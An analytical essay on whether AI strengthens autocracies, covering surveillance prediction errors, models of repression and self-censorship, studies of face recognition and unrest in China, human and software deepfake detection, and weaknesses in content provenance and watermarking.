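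*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes a movement that grew over months despite heavy censorship and surveillance. Prediction may have failed here as well. Either the authorities didn't notice the movement growing, or they noticed and their superiors didn't change course. It is hard to tell which from the outside.

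Anastasopoulos and Lian also point to a March 2022 rule requiring large Chinese platforms to register any recommendation algorithm that could affect public opinion or "social mobilization". They read the register as a record of the state's struggle over how much error to tolerate. But the register covers software that controls which posts people see, so it is poor evidence of how the police set their cut-offs.

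### What fear hides from the ruler

Even an AI that interprets evidence perfectly can only use what people write, say or do, and people who fear the government hide their opinions. The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued in 1998 that this leaves a powerful dictator insecure, a problem called the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear him, "the less the dictator knows what they are really thinking", and the more reason he has to worry.

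*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this difficulty with Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's communist ruler. In August 1968, he spoke to tens of thousands of cheering people in Bucharest's Palace Square. In December 1989, he went out to address another crowd there, which party officials had hastily assembled. Film of the event shows his shock when the crowd jeered him, and he was dead within four days.

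They then turn Wintrobe's idea into a mathematical model, in which the dilemma sometimes disappears. A ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which, but both can see whether people cheer. People always cheer a popular ruler, and they cheer an unpopular one with probability q, which rises with repression. The ruler decides whether to mobilise the security forces, and the opposition then decides whether to challenge him. He falls only if he is unpopular, has not mobilised and faces a challenge. Repression also makes mobilising cheaper, because the forces are already on the payroll.

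Let p be the chance, before anyone cheers, that the ruler is popular. After people cheer, that chance becomes p / (p + (1 − p)q), where q is the chance that people cheer an unpopular ruler divided by the chance that they cheer a popular one. More repression raises q, which makes cheering weaker evidence that the ruler is popular. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens after people cheer. It assumes that p is 30 per cent and that the opposition challenges an unmobilised ruler if it thinks the chance that he is popular is below 60 per cent.

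| Repression | Chance that people cheer an unpopular ruler (q) | Chance that the ruler is popular, given cheers | Value of staying in power, minus the cost of mobilising | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 68% | 10% | The opposition believes the cheers and stays at home |
| Moderate | 50% | 46% | 40% | The ruler gambles on being popular, and falls 54% of the time |
| Extreme | 90% | 32% | 80% | The ruler mobilises every time |

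The moderately repressive ruler is in Ceaușescu's position. He gambles on not mobilising his forces, because that gives him a 46 per cent chance of keeping all the value of power, while mobilising would leave him with 40 per cent of it. The extremely repressive ruler learns even less from the cheers, but he hardly needs the information because he loses little by sending in the forces every time. A police force tolerates false positives for the same reason.

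A partly rigged election can help the moderate ruler. He keeps it honest enough that winning is some evidence of popularity, but cheats enough that he sometimes wins when he is unpopular. With the numbers in the table, the best design raises his chance of survival from 46 to 77 per cent. In the 2026 *American Journal of Political Science* version, Gehlbach and colleagues add that managing information this way can allow a ruler to be more repressive.

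The model checks Wintrobe's logic and does not include AI. It also assumes that the ruler knows no more than the opposition. A government that reads private messages might learn how unpopular it is while its opponents are still guessing, and would then have less need to gamble. But this only works if people say in private what they are afraid to say in public, and Gehlbach and colleagues assume that people may censor themselves even with old friends.

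### Training a censor on censored speech

Software has its own version of the dictator's dilemma, which the political scientist Eddie Yang calls the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Censorship software learns from examples of forbidden speech, and people who fear punishment produce few of them. So the more a government represses people, the worse its software should become at recognising dissent.

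Yang tested this on Chinese censorship, in an experiment that Farrell (2023) describes in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company uses to detect politically sensitive content. He then examined how the model's accuracy changed with the data available to it.

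The software's accuracy fell as repression rose, most of all during political crises. In a crisis, people suddenly write what they have avoided writing for years, and the training data contains few examples of it. Adding more posts from censored sites to the training data barely improved accuracy. Adding posts on similar subjects by Chinese-language users of Twitter, which China's censors don't control, improved it significantly.

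Yang's results were public by July 2023, and the software he tested was a generation older than today's language models. A modern model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from countries without this kind of censorship, so its training already includes a version of the remedy that worked in the experiment. A censor can also tell it to flag any post that mocks the country's leaders, without first collecting thousands of examples. The problem Yang measured is therefore probably much smaller now.

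Yang is less optimistic about a technical solution, and argued in the August 2024 article *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data would not be enough. There is some newer evidence that censorship still affects the models. Waight, Yang and colleagues found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026) that state-controlled media can shape what language models write by shaping the text they learn from. But a model that repeats some propaganda may still be able to recognise a protest slogan.

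Chinese models have another handicap because their makers censor them. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex interviewed Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, two leading researchers on Chinese censorship. Roberts had found that DeepSeek refused some questions about Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. Pan had been using it to plan a relative's trip to the Great Wall when Mao Zedong came up, and the whole conversation vanished. Such deletions would be a serious nuisance for a censor analysing political posts. But Pan says they happen in the application, which sits on top of the model. A police force that ran the model on its own computers could leave that layer out.

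Newly invented language is harder for censors to handle. Law points out that political slang inside China differs from what Chinese speakers write on Western sites, so data from those sites helps only partly. He advises Chinese users of Western sites to write plainly so that censors cannot collect coded language from them.

Censors can still react quickly. In September 2025, a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Chinese social media users discussed it widely, but officials soon suppressed the discussion. According to Law, a user of the Chinese messaging app WeChat sent a colleague a joke about "immortality". It disappeared from the sender's phone, and the colleague never received it. An ordinary list of banned words could have done this, though Law presents the incident as a sign of how powerful AI censorship has become.

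A more recent test suggests that commercial censorship software still judges single posts crudely. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, examined a system sold by a leading Chinese internet company and found a notable gap between its decisions and those of human censors. They concluded that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. These abilities may be more useful to the police than perfect censorship, since someone who has written fifty suspicious posts is easy to find even if the software misses twenty.

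### Officials, arrests and simplified maps

A government can correct a bad prediction only if it finds out that it was wrong. Autocracies are poor at this, partly because the people who collect the information have careers to protect. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that local officials in China have a reason to hide trouble when the country's leaders demand stability and to exaggerate it when they demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software also have reasons to overstate how well it works.

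Farrell thinks machine learning is very unlikely to solve what is basically a political problem. Roberts suggests AI could ease it, because a government would rely less on people whose interests differ from its own. Roberts is right about data that officials never handle. If a computer in the capital reads phone records directly, a local police chief can't alter them first. But Farrell's view holds for information that officials supply, such as the answers that officials in Xinjiang invented to fill in their forms. The Henan case adds another difficulty, because officials there reportedly changed the system's results after it had produced them.

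Even honest police would get misleading feedback, because they investigate the people the system flags and learn little about everyone else. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) simulated this problem, where the system receives the true outcome only for people it selects. In one simulation, the system appeared to score 0.799 on an accuracy scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, but its real score across the whole population was 0.679. Retraining it on its own results did not fix this.

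The simulations were not about policing, but the same mechanism applies there. The system can't learn from a conspirator who is careful enough never to set off an alarm. One solution is to investigate some unflagged people at random, which a police state can do more easily than a bank can lend to random applicants. Preventive arrests are harder to learn from. If the police lock someone up because he might rebel next year, nobody will find out whether he would have.

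The political scientist James Scott described an older form of this mistake in *Seeing Like a State*. Governments need simple categories to count and manage people, but these categories leave out much of what local people know. Governments get into trouble when they impose the categories on society and expect them to fit. Anastasopoulos and Lian see AI surveillance as the latest case. The Health Code is a good example, because it reduced an epidemic to three colours and then controlled people's movements by colour.

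Language models weaken part of Scott's argument. A form can record only the categories its designer thought of, while a model can read a long complaint about a corrupt mayor and summarise it in the writer's own terms. The government's records could therefore contain far more detail. But an official must eventually reduce that detail to a yes or a no, such as whether to let someone board a train.

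People also change their behaviour once they know what surveillance records. They leave their phones at home, invent new slang or wear masks. Anastasopoulos and Lian connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Better AI can learn the new slang faster and treat the evasion itself as suspicious, as police in Xinjiang do with phones that repeatedly go offline. This works well while few people evade surveillance, but if half a city leaves its phones at home, a missing signal no longer helps police pick anyone out.

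### Decisions that nobody has made yet

Better AI should make fewer mistakes in reading a person's records, and it can make rechecking them much easier. But it can't make up for information that was never recorded, such as thoughts people keep to themselves. A sufficiently intrusive state might learn some of those thoughts by using more microphones and informers, but it can't record decisions people haven't made yet.

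Many of the people who held up blank paper in November 2022 probably had no plan to do so in September. They decided after something had happened, or after they saw others in the street. Even if the government had read their September messages perfectly, it would have found that many were angry but almost none were planning to protest. It could have learned which cities were angriest, and that might have been enough for it to change the policy earlier or send in more police.

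A government can do a great deal of harm with bad predictions, so these difficulties do not refute the claim that AI makes repression worse. They are a much bigger problem for the claim that AI could make an autocracy permanent. If one serious conspiracy forms each year and the police catch 97 per cent of them, the chance that they catch every one for a century is about 5 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, they would have to catch 99.9 per cent. However, a conspiracy that escapes the police can still fail for other reasons, and most people who would like to join one never try, because they expect someone to be watching.

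## How being watched keeps people from acting together

A police force that is bad at finding plotters can still deter people from joining them. The 99 per cent accurate test in the earlier example was wrong about nearly everyone it flagged, but someone deciding whether to join the plot cares how much joining would raise her own chance of being flagged. That chance is 1 per cent if she stays at home and 99 per cent if she joins, however rare plotters are.

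The police still have to act on the flags. If they have time to visit only one flagged person in ten, joining adds about 10 percentage points to her risk of punishment, which may still put her off if the penalty is prison. She also has to believe in the risk. Even a system that works perfectly deters nobody if it is kept secret, until people hear about the arrests. If people believe a system works, it can deter a whole city even when it is useless.

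### Private opposition, public support

Fear of this kind makes it hard for anyone to know what other people think. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used the term preference falsification for publicly expressing a political view that one does not privately hold. In his model, nobody expects to change the outcome alone. People choose which side to support publicly by weighing how others will reward or punish the choice and how uncomfortable it would be to pretend. The rewards and punishments depend on how many people support each side, and the discomfort is worst for those who disagree most with what they are saying.

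The government's strongest opponents tend to be the first to stop pretending to support it. Once they do, the opposition looks bigger and joining it becomes less risky, so people with milder objections follow. A government that most people hate can look secure for years and then collapse after a minor shock.

Kuran's main example is Iran. In September 1977, a CIA study described the country as stable and the Shah's position as very secure, but he fled 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put it down.

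AI that reads private messages could extend preference falsification into private life. In an older police state, people might praise the leader at work and complain about him to their friends. If people think software is reading their chats, they may stop complaining there too, and even friends may not find out that they agree.

### One missing person

A single person can decide whether a protest grows. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. He imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

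If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, as in Granovetter's example, the riot ends with one rioter, because everyone else is waiting for at least two. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would describe the original crowd as a mob of radicals and the altered one as respectable citizens watching one deranged rioter.

The police could create this gap by arresting one person, but they would need to know whom to arrest. Fear can have the same effect without that knowledge. If everyone becomes slightly more nervous and wants one more person beside them before joining, the person whose threshold was 0 now has a threshold of 1, and nobody starts.

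Real crowds are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in people's behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to one missing person. In Granovetter's second crowd, for example, the riot would spread to everyone if either of the two people with threshold 2 lost their temper and joined early. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of this each day. The riot then has a 97 per cent chance of spreading within a year if the first protester comes back every day, but only a 1 per cent chance if the police take him away after the first day.

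AI's greatest effect on protests may be to remove the safety of a large crowd. Granovetter assumed that joining a riot gets less risky as it grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one person. If they can arrest 50 people on the day, someone in a crowd of 100 has a 1 in 2 chance of arrest, but someone in a crowd of 10,000 has a 1 in 200 chance. With face recognition, the police can work through the footage afterwards. If they can identify 60 per cent of the faces, each person has a 60 per cent chance of being identified in either crowd. Few governments could quickly imprison the 6,000 people identified in the larger crowd, but many could fine them or have them sacked.

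### A ruler who adjusts the punishment

The ruler does very little in both of these models. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) instead lets him choose how much dissent to tolerate, how closely to watch and how severely to punish. He wants as little dissent as possible, but punishing people is also a burden on him.

Each person wants to express some level of dissent, from 0 to 1, and has a degree of boldness, which measures how much they care about expressing it compared with avoiding punishment. They choose how much to express. The ruler notices dissent of level a with probability v + (1 − v)a, where v is the level of surveillance, so he is more likely to notice louder dissent.

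Punishment can be uniform or proportional. Under uniform punishment, everyone the ruler catches above his limit gets the same penalty, as when a government cuts off the internet regardless of what people were using it for. Under proportional punishment, the penalty grows with the offence, as a speeding fine does.

The table applies the model's formula for uniform punishment to invented numbers. Everyone has a boldness of 2, and the ruler tolerates dissent up to 0.2.

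| Surveillance (v) | Severity of punishment | Who speaks freely despite the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | People whose desired dissent is above 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | People whose desired dissent is above 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | People whose desired dissent is above 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | Nobody |

People who want to express dissent at a level between 0.2 and the cut-off censor themselves down to 0.2. Perfect surveillance silences few more people than partial surveillance here, because loud dissent was already easy to notice, but doubling the penalty silences everyone.

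If punishment is proportional, with surveillance of 0.5 and a severity of 2.5, nobody in this population would express more than 0.4. Someone who wants to express 0.3 does so in full, but someone who wants to express 0.9 settles for 0.4. Proportional punishment thus produces widespread but mild dissent, whereas uniform punishment silences moderates and leaves the most determined opponents speaking. Daymude and colleagues compare this mild dissent to "lying flat", a 2021 Chinese meme about opting out of the culture of overwork, which people mostly shared online, where the stakes were low.

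One proof shows that a ruler can always silence everyone by tolerating no dissent, seeing everything and threatening a penalty that even the boldest person would not accept. Since nobody then speaks out, he never has to punish anyone. The proof assumes that people fully believe the threat before the ruler has punished anyone, and Caplan's account of totalitarian terror makes that assumption doubtful.

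A real ruler would have to find this policy by trial and error. In a simulation, a ruler of 100,000 people changes one setting slightly each round and keeps the change if it lowers his costs. In one run, he first tolerated more and more dissent, because punishing nearly everyone was too expensive. Then he slowly lowered the limit on what he tolerated while increasing surveillance and penalties. People toned down what they said to stay within the limit, so few were left to punish by the time the penalties became extreme. By round 5,000 he had suppressed almost all dissent. That would take about 14 years at one round a day, or nearly a century at one a week.

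When the population was bold enough, the ruler almost never found the repressive policy within 10,000 rounds and usually ended up tolerating nearly everything. Resistance is therefore most useful early, while there are still too many people to punish.

The model assumes surveillance is free for the ruler, which was unrealistic for the Stasi but is less so with AI. It also assumes no false positives, so people who obey are always safe. Most importantly, each person decides alone, which leaves out both the safety of a large crowd and the bandwagon effect that Kuran used to explain revolutions. The model is therefore more useful for explaining how people fall silent than how long they stay silent.

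### What people do when they learn they are being watched

There is decent evidence that people censor themselves even when nobody has threatened them personally, which researchers call a chilling effect. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents Edward Snowden had leaked about the US National Security Agency's surveillance of internet users. Visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately, according to research that Daymude and colleagues cite. The Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* describes a similar effect on Google searches in the United States and 40 of its trading partners. Reading an encyclopedia article was still legal, and probably few of these people expected the police to visit them.

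Threats of punishment seem to have a stronger effect. After Hong Kong's national security law took effect, Twitter users there deleted or restricted their accounts, removed old posts and posted less about politics.

It is hard to tell from such cases whether people are reacting to the surveillance itself or to what the police do with it. A camera programme in Medellín, Colombia, comes closer to separating the two. The city installed cameras in a nearly random pattern, and *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (2020) reports that crime and arrests fell in the places that got them, and that crime did not move to nearby streets. The city had not increased its capacity to monitor the cameras, and prosecutors could not use the footage, so the cameras apparently worked because offenders thought someone might be watching.

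But unlike thieves, who want to go unseen, many protesters want as many people as possible to see them, and some have already accepted that the police will see them too.

### Face recognition and unrest in China

The best-known test of whether AI surveillance reduces unrest is Beraja, Kao and colleagues' *AI-tocracy* (2023). The researchers used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, and searched nearly three million government contracts for police purchases of face recognition. Police bought more face recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area.

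This makes it hard to measure whether the technology works, because if areas with more unrest buy more AI, a simple comparison could make it look as though AI causes unrest. The researchers partly got round this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest and which the police can't control. They predicted how much unrest each area would have, based on local conditions such as thunder and rain and on whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Then they checked whether conditions that favour unrest produced less of it where the police already had more face recognition.

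An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much areas typically differ) in past purchases of face recognition cut the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter, for example from eight additional incidents to six. A similar increase in the combined measure of face recognition and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by about half. Cameras alone didn't reduce unrest.

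The one-quarter figure is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 54 per cent when all the researchers' controls are included. But their checks make a real effect more likely. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

Unlike the weather, the purchases weren't random, so areas that bought more may still have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. MIT News' *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* reports that they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the technology on unrest. They also don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Fewer incidents per quarter are good evidence that AI can help with repression, but they don't show whether the government will last decades longer.

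The study also covers an earlier generation of AI. Face recognition can identify someone at a protest, but it can't read the group chat where people discuss whether to go. Systems that do both might suppress more unrest.

Later research suggests that face recognition works less by frightening crowds than by helping police reach organisers early. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, used 8.2 million street images and records of 136,330 protests in China. It linked face recognition to fewer protests, especially where cameras were densest, and distinguished the deterrent effect of visible cameras from the effect of using software to identify people and intervene. If the title is a fair summary, the police are mostly removing the people with low thresholds. That would fit the finding that cameras alone did little, since cameras are the part of the system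 people can see and be deterred by.

According to the Social Science Research Council's *Under Watchful Eyes*, both human and digital surveillance reduce protests in China, but only a greater presence of human agents makes complaints less likely to grow into unrest. These agents, who are employed to watch a neighbourhood, know the residents and can reassure them or promise to deal with a problem.

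Unrest can fall for reasons other than fear. *Keeping an Eye on the Villain*, by Feng, Ma and colleagues, found that crime fell faster in Chinese cities with denser camera networks, and that residents felt safer and were more satisfied with the government. Some of them may have had less to complain about. But people are also likely to overstate their satisfaction with the government when surveyed, especially in a city full of cameras.

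Carrozza and colleagues cite China Dissent Monitor figures showing that recorded dissent in China has nevertheless continued to rise. This counts against the idea that AI surveillance has already stopped people from protesting, but it doesn't contradict the weather study. Surveillance could prevent a quarter of the incidents that bad wages and land seizures would otherwise cause, and the total could still rise if those grievances grew fast enough.

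### Experiments that nobody dares to make

Kuran's model treats private opinions as fixed, so even a silent population keeps its hidden opposition. A longer-lasting danger is that people stop forming those opinions. In July 2026, Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* made an argument of this kind about social change. (Schneier on Security is the blog of Bruce Schneier, an American security expert.)

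Its examples are same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana, which were both once illegal and widely considered immoral. Over several decades, many people came to accept them while they were still illegal, and then the law changed. For that to happen, some people had to break the law and others had to see that the results weren't terrible. If AI detects every offence and punishes it at once, people may never break the law, and the rest of society won't have any results to learn from.

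The argument helps explain how fear could have a more permanent effect in a dictatorship. People who grow up without ever meeting an open dissenter or visiting an illegal church may have fewer objections to hide. Surveillance would then reduce how many people oppose the regime, as well as how many say so.

The essay goes too far in saying social progress would become impossible. People can also change their minds through argument, foreign examples or personal experience, and a government may choose not to enforce every rule. Decades of censorship in communist Eastern Europe still left plenty of opposition for the revolutions of 1989. But those governments couldn't listen to most private conversations, so people had far more room to keep their doubts alive.

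### When the bluff fails

If fear depends on what people believe about surveillance, it could fade when they learn that the system works less well than they thought. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this weakness the "panopticon bluff" in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a round prison, the panopticon, where one guard could see into any cell but the prisoners never knew whether he was looking. A government that advertises all-seeing AI gets obedience from people it isn't watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that this obedience is brittle, because resentment builds while people obey and they lose their fear once they see the system fail. They also cite research showing that people are less willing to trust an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

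Some mistakes by a surveillance system weaken fear much more than others. When the system misses people who openly break the rules, as when Iranian women go unveiled in front of cameras, everyone can see that disobedience is sometimes safe. When it punishes the wrong person, as with the false red health codes in Henan, people learn that it is unfair, but not that it misses people who disobey. That may make them angry, but it can also make them more careful.

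A bluff about surveillance can also last because it deters the people who would expose it. Suppose people believe the police catch nine critics in ten, when they really catch one in ten. If a hundred people spoke out, about ninety would get away with it and everyone could see that the risk was lower than they thought. But they can't learn this while everyone stays silent. Better AI also makes the threat less of a bluff. By 2022, someone who ignored the cameras in the Moscow metro because he had heard they didn't work would have been making a serious mistake.

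Surveillance can fail to prevent resistance, and can even provoke it. Broadstreet's *Does Surveillance Work?*, a blog post by researchers who studied the secret police in communist Poland, reports that autocracies with more surveillance had more protest, both in the 1980s and in 2019. This may be partly because governments watch restless places more closely, a problem the weather study tried to avoid. The researchers expect digital surveillance to provoke less anger than informers and agents, because people notice it less. But surveillance that people don't notice can't frighten them. A ruler might therefore publicize street cameras and keep quiet about the software that reads messages.

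Fear should work best against small groups with separate complaints. A worker whose employer hasn't paid him can't tell how many others would join him, and the police can deal with him individually. The people around him see him punished and learn that the threat is real.

Surveillance should be worst at deterring collective action when a single policy hurts nearly everyone at once, as China's lockdowns did before the White Paper protests. People can then guess what their neighbours think without asking, and many of them may protest on the same day. People also fear punishment less when they already face something as bad, or when the crowd becomes too large for the state to punish even afterwards.

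A crowd can only grow large if people can tell that others have joined. Someone across town who will join only after 40 others have can't count the people in the square. She depends on photographs, videos and messages, and has to believe they are real.

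## What happens to shared evidence when fakes cannot be told from recordings

A video of soldiers shooting into a crowd can bring people onto the streets if they believe it and expect their neighbours to believe it too. Public knowledge consists of facts that citizens can establish together and know that others accept. Generated media could damage it by making people believe in events that never happened or doubt genuine recordings. Doubt may be more useful to a dictator, and some evidence suggests it is already growing.

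### How well people spot fakes

Some generated videos of a person talking now look as real to viewers as genuine footage, at least in short silent clips. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) took 271 real clips of people speaking to a camera, in a studio or at an official event, and made matching fakes with seven recent video generators. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, labelled silent five-second clips as real or fake.

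Participants recognised 52.6 per cent of the fakes overall, but only 25.2 per cent of those from the generator whose fakes were hardest to spot. They also called 24.0 per cent of the real clips fake, and the two rates would be about this close if participants could not tell that generator's fakes from real footage. The 25.2 per cent is based on only 107 answers, so the true figure could be between about 18 and 34 per cent.

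The generator whose fakes were hardest to detect was a version of LTX 2.3, an open-weight model that can turn one photograph into a video. It took about three minutes to make each clip on a single high-end chip. The researchers left official statements out of their tests of commercial generators because of the platform's restrictions, but nobody can enforce such restrictions on a model that people run on their own computers.

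The average result is less alarming than the paper's subtitle, *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*. Viewers were still about twice as likely to call a fake clip fake as to call a real one fake, and they caught three quarters of the clips from two of the commercial generators. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) also found large differences between kinds of fake. Its 87 participants spotted 79 per cent of clips made by animating an image and 43 per cent of clips made from a written description. In *DF26*, the animated images were harder to spot. The two studies used different subjects and generators, so neither kind of fake is reliably easier to spot.

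People seem to spot deepfakes better when they know the speaker. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026), 195 young adults watched online videos of public figures, with sound. They correctly identified 72 per cent of the deepfakes and 79 per cent of the real videos, and many said they had used what they knew about the person or event. Such knowledge wouldn't help them much with a video of an unknown soldier in an unfamiliar street.

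Newer fakes aren't always harder to spot. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 524 people in which faces from OpenAI's 2025 image generator were easier to recognise as fake than faces from a 2020 system, apparently because they looked too perfect. A few minutes of training on the newer generator's typical flaws raised accuracy on single images from 82 to 94 per cent. Five months later, accuracy across the whole experiment had not clearly declined. Such training should stop working once developers fix the flaws.

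The evidence on voices suggests more directly that people have come to doubt real recordings. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated a 2021 experiment in which visitors to a website listened to clips and guessed whether each voice was real. The first round had 472 participants and 13 voice-generating systems, and the second had 1,768 participants and 138 systems. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9 to 71.2 per cent, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent, so people in the second round called more than a third of the genuine recordings fake.

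Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the flaws in fakes as well as before and have only become more suspicious. But people also seem to have become worse at telling fakes from real clips. In 2021, the share of fakes that people called fake was 46 percentage points higher than the share of real clips they called fake, and by 2026 the gap was 35 points. If people call more clips of both kinds fake, they should catch more fakes, unless the fakes have improved.

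The fall in trust may also be smaller than it looks. Two of the three collections of real speech used in 2026 didn't exist in 2021, so some of those recordings may just sound stranger. The participants chose to play a fake-spotting game, and half of the clips were fake, which would make people suspicious. Müller also works at Resemble AI, which sells generated voices. The study is decent evidence that people distrust real speech when they are looking for fakes, but weaker evidence about how they listen to a message from a friend.

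All of these experiments test people individually. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now*, a 2026 paper, studies a Reddit forum where users examine suspicious media together. It points out that most earlier work uses a fixed set of clips and an explicit test. In real life, people can ask who filmed a video and whether anyone else was there.

### Software that looks for fakes

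Detection software can find traces that people can't see, but it often fails on fakes from generators it wasn't trained on. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors, all trained on an older collection of manipulated faces, on new videos. Each detector's score was how often it rated a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real clip, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. One detector scored 94.3 per cent on a set of face swaps and similar manipulations but 49.8 per cent on the new videos, where the best of the nine scored 69.7 per cent.

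Much of this failure came from old training data. When the researchers retrained one detector on videos from a single open-weight generator, its score on clips from the commercial generator Grok Imagine rose from 66.5 to 96.8 per cent, although it had not been trained on any of that generator's clips. Its score on another commercial generator, Kling, didn't improve. Retraining it on videos from LTX 2.3 instead lowered its average score. Developers can therefore update detectors to handle new generators, but they can't be sure which generators an update will cover.

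The same problem probably affects audio. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their game was right 94.5 per cent of the time, but its training data may have included fakes from some of the voice systems used in the game. Its accuracy fell to about 84 per cent on two of the newer types.

Detection also has a theoretical limit. Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* that if a generator produces every possible image exactly as often as it occurs among real photographs, no detector can do better than always guessing the more common kind. This is because a detector can only use differences in how often an image occurs among real and generated images, and such a generator leaves none. If 70 per cent of the images are real, the best possible detector is right 70 per cent of the time, which it can achieve by calling every image real.

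A generator can fool people without meeting that condition, and current ones probably don't come close to meeting it. In the same paper's experiments with small images, a well-trained detector was nearly perfect on most datasets. The LTX 2.3 clips that viewers couldn't tell from real footage were among the easier ones for several detectors to identify.

When most footage is genuine, even a good detector can flag more real recordings than fakes. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report by Microsoft staff, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) guess that in-house detectors could be about 95 per cent accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. Suppose people upload 100,000 clips of a protest and 1 per cent are fake. A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds would flag 950 fakes and 4,950 genuine recordings. Police have the same base-rate problem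 when they look for plotters, but here the government can benefit from the mistakes, because officials could use the false alarms to discredit thousands of real videos.

### Proving where a recording came from

Instead of looking for signs of forgery, a camera could attach proof of where a recording came from. The main system for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta. It uses a provenance record, a signed record attached to a file that says where the file came from and how someone changed it. The process works roughly as follows:

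1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a list of statements about the file, such as when it made the file and whether it used AI.
2. It calculates a short code from the file's contents, called a hash, and adds it to the record. Changing the protected contents would change the hash.
3. It signs the record with a secret digital key and includes a certificate that identifies the signer.
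4. Anyone who receives the file can run software that checks the signature, looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones, and calculates the hash again to see whether it matches.

A valid record shows that a particular signer vouched for a particular file, but not that the events in the file happened. A person could point a trustworthy camera at a screen showing a deepfake, and the camera would sign the result.

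Records are also easy to lose. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove them. A video that has passed through three messaging apps will probably arrive without a record, whether it is real or fake.

A watermark survives more of this handling because it is part of the picture or sound. The generator adds a pattern of changes too small for people to notice, and a decoder later checks for it. Google says it has used its watermark, SynthID, on more than 100 billion images and videos (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*). Anyone can now upload a file to a public detector, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page lists OpenAI and NVIDIA among the partners whose content the detector recognises.

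SynthID can show that a file came from a participating company's AI, but a file without the watermark could have come from a different generator. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave the watermark out, and skilled attackers can remove it. Young and colleagues recommend using a watermark to find a stored copy of a file's provenance record when the original has been lost. This would make both systems more useful, but they still expect governments with advanced capabilities to defeat the combination. Microsoft helped found C2PA, which sets the standard for provenance records, so Microsoft's staff had no obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness.

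Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the National Security Agency and the company Hacker Factor, found more basic faults. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, they replaced the timestamp on a signed image and changed the recorded location of a photograph from a Google phone, and the checking software detected neither change. Another man had got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon cancelled the camera's certificate, but months later one approved checker still reported the signature as valid, while another reported it as invalid. An image from an Arizona state pilot programme stopped passing the checks within a year, although nobody had changed the file.

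Engineers could fix most of these faults, and the group behind the standard has already adopted some of the team's suggestions. Getting people to use the system may be harder. *C2PA content credentials*, a monitoring page from the news industry standards body IPTC, found records on 15 of 6,845 website images (0.22 per cent) in July 2026. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site. OpenAI had signed six, and no camera maker had signed any.

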